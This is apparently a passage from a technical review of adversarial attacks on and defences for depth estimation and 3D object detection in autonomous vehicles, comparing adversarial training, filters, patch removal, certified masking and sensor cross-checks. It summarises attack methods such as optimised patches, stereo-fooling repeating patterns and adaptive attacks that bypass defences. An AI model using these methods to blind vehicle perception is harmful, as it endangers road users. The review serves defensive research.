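Here b controls how much the attack brightens the pixel, and γ sets how abruptly the penalty rises. A second term of the same form covers darkening. When b is well below zero, the pixel stays unchanged and the penalty is close to 0. When b is well above zero, the penalty is close to 1, and changing the pixel further adds almost nothing to it. The optimisation therefore leaves most pixels unchanged and changes the others strongly, much as a patch does, but the changed pixels need not form a single block.

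Training at 5 to 10 m gave better protection than training at 5 to 30 m, even though the tests covered the wider range. Cheng and colleagues explain that a distant car covers few pixels, so attacks on it are weak and the network learns less from them. The reconstruction loss probably adds to this effect, because a 1 m depth error shifts the copied colours by about 7 pixels for a car at 7 m but by only 0.4 pixels for one at 30 m.

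### From 6.08 m to 0.25 m

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 in this way and compared it with two alternatives. One uses the original network's predictions for clean images as labels. The other, contrastive learning, trains the network to produce similar internal features for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The table gives the mean depth error in metres for the three versions trained on attacks that change a tenth of the pixels. The PGD bounds are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

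| Attack | Original | Reconstruction | Predicted labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of pixels, any change | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| 1/3 of pixels, any change | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| PGD, bound 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 12.74 |
| PGD, bound 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 20.14 |
| Patch on 1/10 of the object | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 6.40 |

The reconstruction method reduced the error by 96 per cent in the main test. Both papers compare its error of 0.25 m with 1.18 m for training on predicted labels, but the model with the 1.18 m error was trained on PGD attacks. The fairer comparison is with the 0.94 m error of the predicted-label model that was trained on the same kind of attack as the reconstruction method.

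Wrong labels explain only a small part of the remaining gap. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the predicted labels with true depth, the error fell from 0.94 to 0.75 m, still three times that of the reconstruction method. They attribute that method's advantage to its similarity to the network's original training. Both papers state that every hardened model resisted every attack better than the original, but three results in the contrastive column contradict this.

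The kind of attack used in training also mattered. When the attacker could change a third of the pixels, a version trained with the reconstruction loss on PGD attacks had an error of 4.32 m, compared with 0.52 m for the version in the table. The protection of the version in the table transferred better. Although it had not trained on PGD, its error against the 0.1 bound was 1.53 m, only slightly higher than the PGD-trained version's 1.38 m.

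Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly on clean KITTI images. Monodepth2's mean error rose from 2.125 to 2.16 m, and its root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 4 per cent. DepthHints' mean error rose a little more, by 5 per cent. Fine-tuning took about 10 hours on one graphics card. Training from scratch took about 70 hours and gave more protection, but it raised the error on clean images to 2.468 m.

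Gains were similar on other networks and in indoor scenes. For attacks on a tenth of the pixels, the error fell from 3.19 to 0.27 m on DepthHints and from 2.68 to 0.30 m on ManyDepth. In indoor scenes, Monodepth2's error fell from 3.87 to 0.16 m. These networks all predate 2024, and comparable results for Depth Anything and its successors are still missing.

### One training car, seen from behind

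The 0.25 m applies to the car used in training, a black BMW. Cheng and colleagues also attacked four objects that the network had not trained on:

| Object | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Black BMW (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Blue Toyota | 4.26 m | 0.65 m |
| White Subaru | 4.26 m | 1.41 m |
| Grey Volvo | 6.38 m | 1.57 m |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m |

The defence still removes 64 to 85 per cent of the error on the new objects, but the remaining error is up to six times the headline figure. Training on more cars would be the obvious remedy, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how much it helps.

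Varied attack patterns are harder to produce. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, argue that patches optimised on the same full set of images tend to exploit the same weakness, so a model trained on them remains vulnerable to attacks on other weaknesses. One conventional patch against the 2D detector YOLOv5 took them 49 hours. They instead optimised each patch on a small random sample of images, starting from the previous patch, and made 25 patches in 113 hours. These were slightly weaker on average, with a success rate of 60 per cent compared with 67 for the conventional patch. Lee and colleagues report that training on the more varied patches made the detector more robust, but nobody has yet shown the same for depth estimation.

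Cheng and colleagues' digital attacks were adaptive, since they ran new white-box attacks against each hardened network. This is a much better test than reusing old patterns, but two results suggest that the search did not find the worst patterns. First, patterns made for the network trained on predicted labels caused an error of 0.29 m on the reconstruction-trained network, slightly more than the 0.25 m from attacking that network directly. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Second, APGD, which adjusts its own step size and is usually stronger than plain PGD, caused an error of only 0.93 m at the 0.1 bound, while plain PGD caused 1.53 m. The differences are small in metres, and the hardened network is clearly harder to fool than the original, but the reported errors are best read as lower bounds on the largest error an attacker could cause.

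The patch test in the table is also fairly mild. It uses the attack from *Monocular Depth Estimators*, which caused 2.71 m of error on the unprotected network. The group's own car patch caused 16.84 m of error at a distance of 7 m, but neither paper reports its depth error on a hardened network.

That patch appears only in the physical test. Cheng and colleagues printed it, attached it to a moving car and ran the original and the hardened Monodepth2 on the same video. The original network's depth map had a hole where the car was, and the hardened network filled it in. They report example frames and a video, but no error values or detection rates. Since both networks processed the same frames, the test also doesn't show how a patch optimised against the hardened network would affect it.

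Cheng and colleagues argue that a model that resists digital attacks will also resist physical ones, because printing and changing light weaken a pattern. This is reasonable for the same kind of pattern on the same surface. But a flat board has no curved panels, and the synthesis leaves out glare and reflections. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and reply that most physical attacks use patches on flat surfaces.

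That reply doesn't cover whole-object textures such as 3D²Fool. The hardened network was trained and tested on views within 30 degrees of straight behind, while 3D²Fool works best from the side. No test allowed unlimited changes to more than a third of the pixels. It is encouraging that the error grew only from 0.25 to 0.52 m as the attacker's share of the pixels rose from a tenth to a third, but a full texture seen from the side covers a larger area and appears at an angle outside the network's training. The weather-trained RobustDepth resisted 3D²Fool fairly well, so combining the two kinds of training may be worth testing.

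The training alters only the target object, so it also leaves out attacks through the surroundings or the lens. Cheng and colleagues say the method may not help against distortions such as a water droplet on the lens, because these are not optimised patterns. The same doubt applies to a scratched lens cover, even though an attacker can choose where to put the scratch.

### Hardening 3D detectors

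Missing labels are less of a problem for training 3D detectors than for training depth models, because developers usually train detectors on labelled boxes. They can attack an image and keep the original boxes as the correct answer, but published tests of this approach are small.

Li and colleagues tried it against *SABER*, their adversarial object that stands beside a car. They replaced 10 per cent of BEVDet's training images with versions attacked by PGD, in which each pixel changed by at most 8 brightness steps, and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs (passes through the training data). They then inserted the object they had optimised on the standard BEVDet. The table gives mAP, followed by the share of vehicles lost when the adversarial object replaced a plain grey cylinder:

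| Detector | No object | Grey cylinder | Adversarial object | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 45.4% |
| Hardened BEVDet | 0.284 | 0.251 | 0.176 | 34.6% |

The object still hid about a third of the vehicles. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that it can bypass simple defences. It is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the training lasted only two epochs and only a tenth of the data was attacked. The training attacks also differed greatly from the object, which concentrates strong colours in one place. In the depth tests, training on PGD gave poor protection against large changes to a third of the pixels.

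Even this light training reduced the object's effect. Replacing the cylinder with the adversarial object lowered mAP by 42 per cent on the standard detector and by 30 per cent on the hardened one. However, the training also lowered mAP without any object from 0.309 to 0.284, a much larger relative drop than Monodepth2 showed on clean images. Part of the improvement may come from imperfect transfer, since Li and colleagues had not optimised the object against the hardened detector. A new object made for that detector would probably lower its mAP more.

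A developer with a sample of a whole-car texture such as BEVCA could also train the detector on images of cars covered in it. Even if the detector then recognised those cars, an attacker could optimise a new texture against the updated detector, so recognising them would be little evidence that the detector could resist a new texture.

The choice of training attack matters for LiDAR detectors because a detector that resists one attack can be vulnerable to another. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attacked two older and two more recent detectors and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. On nuScenes, slightly shifting the points lowered average precision for cars by 65.5 per cent on CenterPoint but by only 10.0 per cent on PointPillars. Adding points lowered it by 3.9 per cent on CenterPoint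 and 85.4 per cent on PointPillars. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend training future detectors on attacked data. Training PointPillars only on shifted points would target the attack it already resists.

*APC* (2026) addresses this problem for networks that recognise objects in point clouds. It trains on several kinds of attack together and learns a small correction to add to each point before recognition. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) tested adversarial training on a network that uses LiDAR to work out the vehicle's own position. Training on 1,000 attacked samples brought the network's success rate under attack close to its normal level. Neither result covers detecting cars or people in a full street scene. The defences that *Hi-ALPS* (2025) lists for such scenes rely on physical properties of the point cloud, such as distances between points and which objects should hide others.

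## Filtering, certification and cross-checks at run time

Developers can't always retrain a depth network, for instance when they buy it from a supplier. They can still filter the image before it reaches the network, or check the output against other evidence. But an attacker who knows about the filter F can optimise a patch against D(F(x)) instead of D(x), where D is the depth network and x is the image, so a filter that stops existing patches may do little against one made this way.

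### Filters for the whole image

Cheng and colleagues tested their car patch against five filters: JPEG compression, reducing each colour to between 4 and 32 levels, median blur, random noise and an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it). All five rely on the assumption that the attack depends on detail the network can do without. Only median blur brought the depth error below 5 m, but it also made the estimates for the unpatched car much worse.

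A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a window around it, which erases any blotch that fills less than half the window. Erasing a blotch 10 pixels wide needs a window about 15 pixels wide. In Monodepth2's input, the rear of a car 35 m away measures only about 19 by 16 pixels, so the same window would also erase the car's tyres and shadow, which show where it meets the road.

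Cheng and colleagues reused a patch optimised without any filter, so even these results favour the defence. Blurring did not fully remove even the faint digital changes made by Wong and colleagues, which should be the easiest to filter out.

### Finding and removing the patch

A more selective defence changes only the suspicious part of the image. It estimates a mask M̂ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and fills that area with a neutral colour c:

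x̂ = x′ · (1 − M̂) + c · M̂

The network then runs on x̂. This defence assumes that the patch differs recognisably from the rest of the scene and that enough of the object remains visible without the patch.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared such defences on 2D person detection, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table gives average precision (AP) for people in per cent, first as a mean over all tests and then for the worst combination of detector and attack. Without a defence, the mean was 30.7:

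| Defence | What marks an area as a patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Resemblance to patches seen in training | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| NAPGuard | Resemblance to patches seen in training | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | Content that doesn't fit the surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| LGS | Sharp local changes in brightness | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Jedi | High disorder in the pixel values | 58.9 | 19.0 |
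| DIFFender | Poor fit with a generative image model | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| NutNet | Poor fit with a generative image model | 76.5 | 55.8 |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 m. In tests with printed patches, it also made dangerous errors on clean parts of the scene, mistaking people for patches and removing them from the image.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped the most attacks from succeeding. A defence should therefore be judged by what the object detector finds once the defence has been applied, as Zheng, Sun and colleagues recommend.

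**Natural-looking patches.** Most of the defences did little against patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Against one such patch, AP with SAC was 73.5 per cent, the same as without a defence. But without a defence, this patch did much less damage than a conventional one, which lowered AP to 36.6 per cent. Zheng, Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how much natural-looking patches differ from the defences' training examples. Retraining SAC on their larger collection raised AP from 4.2 to 71.3 per cent against a type of patch not in that collection. The same retraining raised AP with another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.3 to 22.4 per cent. Depth patches disguised as dirt, posters or road markings could pose the same problem.

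Zheng, Sun and colleagues also tested the defences against adaptive attacks. A smoother patch easily bypassed LGS, and SAC failed easily too. PAD held up well, which they attribute to its large segmentation model making useful gradients hard to obtain. That hinders gradient-based optimisation, but it doesn't prove that no patch can defeat PAD.

A second comparison supports this doubt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, tested several of the same defences on a network that classifies rendered 3D objects. Their adaptive attack replaces steps that have no usable gradient with smooth approximations. SAC had trained on attack patches in this test:

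| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Success of ordinary attack (EoT) | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 83.2% | 92.4% | 100% |
| LGS | 85.9% | 61.9% | 93.5% |
| PAD | 87.2% | 27.1% | 90.5% |
| DIFFender | 80.2% | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| SAC | 88.0% | 9.5% | 57.0% |

PAD reduced clean accuracy by only one percentage point but failed in nine out of ten cases under the adaptive attack. The task differs from person detection, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but PAD's robustness isn't general. DIFFender's result looks odd because the adaptive attack was less effective than the ordinary one. An attacker could have used the ordinary patch instead, so 45.1 per cent understates the risk.

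### What removal would have to achieve for depth

None of these tests measures depth. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) also review defences only for image classification and object detection in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, and mention depth estimation only when discussing attacks.

Filling in a suspected patch may protect a detector but not a depth network. A detector can recognise a person from the head and legs even if a grey square hides the torso, whereas a depth network has to give the right distance across the car, and the filled area is itself an unusual pattern that could disturb the estimate. A useful test would measure the mean depth error with the filler on a clean car, a car with an existing patch, and a car with a patch optimised through the defence.

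If a patch covers a ninth of a car's rear, a defence that masks the patch and fills the gap from its surroundings can draw on the other eight ninths. A texture such as 3D²Fool leaves only the windows, lights and wheels, so the same defence paints an empty road where the car was and completes the attack. Zheng, Sun and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on detectors. Larger patches were easier to locate, but the detectors recovered less well after the patches were removed. For a whole-object texture, it would be safer to treat the suspicious area as a possible obstacle.

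### Proofs by masking and voting

A certified defence assumes a maximum patch size and uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. It therefore doesn't have to find the patch.

Suppose nine masks are enough to cover every possible patch position in a photograph of a stop sign, and the classifier labels all nine masked copies "stop". An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label of the full image to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch, so that masked copy is pixel-for-pixel identical to the one made from the clean photograph, and the classifier still labels it "stop". The mismatch with the full image's label triggers a warning, whatever the patch looks like.

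To recover the right answer as well, the defence adds a second mask. With nine masks there are 36 different pairs, and the proof requires the answer "stop" for every single mask and every pair on the clean photograph. Under attack, the defence works like this:

1. Apply each mask once and note which copies give a different answer from the full image.
2. Add every possible second mask to each of those copies.
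3. Accept an answer only if it stays the same under all the second masks.

If the first mask covers the patch, the answer stays "stop" under every second mask. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks covers it and restores "stop", so a wrong answer can't stay the same under every second mask.

Another family of defences uses voting. The classifier labels many small parts of the image separately, and the most common label wins. Suppose 70 of 100 parts are labelled "stop", 20 are labelled "speed limit", and a patch can touch at most 15 parts. Even if all 15 switch from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 55 to 35. Classifiers often label small parts poorly, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

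In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) improve the masking approach with HiCert, which guarantees a warning for harmful patches. For patches covering 2 per cent of an ImageNet photograph, HiCert narrowed the gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 to 0.1 percentage points. It can also flag clean images, because it warns whenever the prediction on a masked copy has low confidence.

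The standard two-mask proof starts from a clean image, but software on the road doesn't know whether its input is clean. An image with a successful patch fails the agreement test, because the masked copy that hides the patch gives a different answer. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks to certify answers for such images. It reached 35.1 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about 0.5 per cent of an image 224 pixels square.

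Certified defences also exist for 2D detection. In the comparison by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, one of these, ObjectSeeker, raised AP for people from 32.2 to 69.2 per cent on YOLOv3 with one patch per scene. NutNet, which has no certificate, reached 87.4 per cent. However, the attack in this test was not adaptive. For the objects it can certify, ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers every attack within its assumptions, including adaptive ones.

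### From a class label to metres

Depth estimates can't be expected to agree exactly, because almost any mask changes them slightly. The two-mask argument still works for a single number if the estimates are allowed to differ by a set tolerance. Suppose that on the clean image, every estimate of a car's distance with one or two masks lies between 9 and 11 m. The defence accepts a first mask only if all the estimates with a second mask lie within 2 m of one another.

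Under attack, the first mask that covers the patch passes this test. Any other first mask that passes must have one estimate made with the patch covered, which lies between 9 and 11 m. The other estimates for that mask differ from this one by at most 2 m, so every accepted estimate lies between 7 and 13 m.

This bound is useful only if masks barely change the estimate, which seems doubtful. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth needs a clear edge where an object meets the road. A mask over the tyres could therefore change the estimate for the whole car and make the bound too wide to help with braking. A complete depth map also needs a bound for every pixel, including those under the masks, where the network can only infer depth from the rest of the image.

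Proofs are harder for a 3D detector because it outputs a list of boxes. Masks can remove boxes or create new ones, so a proof needs a rule for matching boxes and has to cover false boxes as well as missed cars. For LiDAR, the mask would have to cover both the attacker's object and the shadow behind it, where the object has blocked returns.

Certification is also slow, because nine masks and their 36 pairs require 45 runs of the network. Monodepth2 took 22 ms per image on the graphics card used by Wong and colleagues, so one certified estimate would take about a second. A whole-car texture also exceeds any reasonable limit on patch size, and a mask large enough to cover it would hide the car.

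### Checks against the road and earlier frames

Physical rules can expose some false depth maps without identifying a pattern. On a flat road, a camera at height Y can't see anything y pixels below the horizon that is farther away than the road itself:

Z ≤ f · Y / y

If a car is 7 m away and the camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and sits 1.65 m above the road, the middle of the car's rear, 0.75 m above the ground, appears about 93 pixels below the horizon. The line of sight through that pixel meets a flat road 12.8 m away, so nothing seen there can be farther than that. Cheng and colleagues' patch raised the car's average estimated depth from about 7 m to about 24 m, which would break this rule over much of the car.

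The check needs an accurate horizon and a nearly flat road. A 10-pixel error in the horizon raises the limit in this example only to 14.3 m, but for a point 20 pixels below the horizon, the same error raises it from 59 to 119 m. The check also accepts any depth up to the road's, so an attack that gives the car the depth of the background can pass. Wong and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in digital images, and Zhao, Huai and colleagues demonstrated them with a texture covering the whole car.

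A check for consistency over time is even easier to pass if the error is steady. Suppose a pattern doubles the estimated distance of a parked car while the vehicle approaches at 10 m/s. The estimate then shrinks by 20 m every second, which conflicts with the speedometer. But if the vehicle follows a moving car at a constant 7 m, the estimate stays at 14 m and nothing looks wrong. The check could therefore miss the persistent errors in Cheng and colleagues' field test.

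False alarms limit how strict such checks can be. At 10 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags one clean frame in a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour. Responding only after several consecutive frames are flagged reduces that number but delays the response to a real attack.

### Two cameras and a repeating pattern

A stereo camera calculates distance from disparity, the sideways shift of a point between its two images. This seems to make it a stronger check, because the colours on a car shouldn't affect the result as long as the software matches the right points. However, a repeating pattern can cause wrong matches because many of its points look alike.

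With KITTI's stereo cameras, a surface 5 m away shifts by about 78 pixels between the left and right images. If its pattern repeats every 36 pixels, shifts of 42 and 6 pixels match almost as well, and they correspond to distances of about 9 and 65 m.

*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that repetition alone had little effect on estimated depth. The network RAFT-Stereo placed a repeating patch at 7.1 m when it was actually 7 m away. Adding regular gaps between the repeated elements in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 m.

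The DepthVanish attack therefore optimises the gaps and the texture together. One term in its loss rewards errors on the patch, a second favours clear light and dark areas, and a third removes fine detail. In KITTI images, the STTR network estimated 92 per cent of the patch's pixels to be much too far away, compared with less than 5 per cent for patches adapted from earlier digital attacks.

Xing and colleagues also fooled several networks with printed patches, though the depth errors were smaller than in the digital tests. They attribute this partly to taking the left and right photographs separately. The patches also disturbed the depth maps of a commercial Intel RealSense camera. They report these physical results as example images, without error values.

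*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* tests an attack, PatchHunter, on unknown networks. PatchHunter needs only the network's output and searches about 44,000 combinations of simple properties such as shape, texture and repetition. The most effective patterns usually combined repetition, sharp edges and many small holes, which interrupt the smooth surfaces that stereo methods assume.

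On nine networks, including Mocha from 2024 and Monster from 2025, the PatchHunter attack caused errors in 62 to 90 per cent of the patch's pixels. A pixel counted as an error if its estimated disparity, the shift between the two stereo images, was wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5 per cent. Monster combines stereo matching with monocular depth estimation, so using both in one network did not prevent the attack.

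The patterns also transferred well between networks. The score was above 0.5 in 60 per cent of the 72 pairings of a source network with a different target, while patches optimised pixel by pixel scored below 0.1 in at least 85 per cent of pairings. PatchHunter seems to exploit matching itself more than one network's peculiarities, and it also distorted the output of three older stereo methods that use no learning.

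On a real vehicle, the effect faded quickly with distance:

| Distance | Patch optimised pixel by pixel | PatchHunter |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| 4–6 m | 0.072 | 0.672 |
| 6–8 m | 0.039 | 0.373 |
| 8–10 m | 0.082 | 0.223 |

Small depth errors can produce a high score. With KITTI's cameras, a pixel at 5 m already counts as wrong if it appears at 5.3 m, and one at 10 m if it appears at 10.9 m. The score also doesn't measure the direction of the error or anything outside the patch. PatchHunter therefore shows that stereo matching is unreliable on such patterns, but not how often a vehicle would fail to brake.

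Fine-tuning three of the networks on similar patterns almost eliminated the errors that the old patterns caused. A new search against the fine-tuned networks still found patterns that scored 0.29 to 0.34.

So a second camera alone is not enough, but it could make an attack harder if the software compares the stereo estimate with a separate monocular one, because the attacker's pattern would have to cause the same false distance in both. Neither stereo study tested this comparison.

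### LiDAR as a reference

The PatchHunter study suggests using LiDAR to correct stereo errors but did not test this. A printed patch hardly changes the distances LiDAR measures, so software could compare the LiDAR returns inside a car's outline with the camera's depth estimate. A large mismatch, such as 7 m from LiDAR and 24 m from the depth map, would indicate an error. The comparison must happen outside the network, because patches visible only to the camera have fooled detectors that fuse the two sensors internally.

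Checking the camera against the lidar assumes that the attacker has changed only a car's appearance. Some adversarial objects fool both sensors at once, and an attacker can also inject or suppress laser returns. When the sensors disagree, the software still needs a rule for which one to trust.

### Looking again from somewhere else

A robot that doubts what it sees can move its camera. Yang and colleagues train a system called Rein-EAD to do this. One part combines each new image with a memory of earlier ones, and another chooses the next camera movement. The underlying image network stays frozen, but both added parts need training. They learn to minimise

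E[ L(final answer) + λ · uncertainty of the final answer ]

after several movements, so an early view can be worthwhile even if it helps only in combination with a later one. The method assumes that the pattern can't support the same wrong answer from every view.

Yang and colleagues tested vehicle detection in the CARLA simulator with patches covering a quarter of the vehicle's bounding box in the front view. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. PatchZero is another defence that finds and removes patches, here trained on attack examples:

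| Defence | No patch | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| LGS | 80.3 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 51.3 |
| PatchZero | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| Rein-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Rein-EAD outperformed the undefended detector even when no patch was present, presumably because extra views also help with ordinary images. Its advantage is largest against AdvCaT, which the removal defences handled poorly.

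The adaptive tests used other tasks. In face recognition, the strongest adaptive attack made the system accept the wrong person in 7.4 per cent of cases and miss the right one in 14.4 per cent. In 3D object classification, the adaptive attack succeeded in 29.0 per cent of cases, compared with 4.2 per cent for the ordinary EoT attack. The rates for the other defences were well above 29.0 per cent.

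The results depend on more than extra views. A face attack designed to work from several angles still succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time when the camera moved randomly. Adding the trained memory reduced the success rate to about 31 per cent, and the complete system reduced it to 7.4 per cent.

The method suits a drone or an indoor robot better than a car, because a car has to decide whether to brake for a truck before it can drive around it. Yang and colleagues did not test depth estimation, and the patches in their vehicle test left most of each vehicle's surface unchanged. A texture such as 3D²Fool, which is optimised for views from every side of the car, would be a much harder test.
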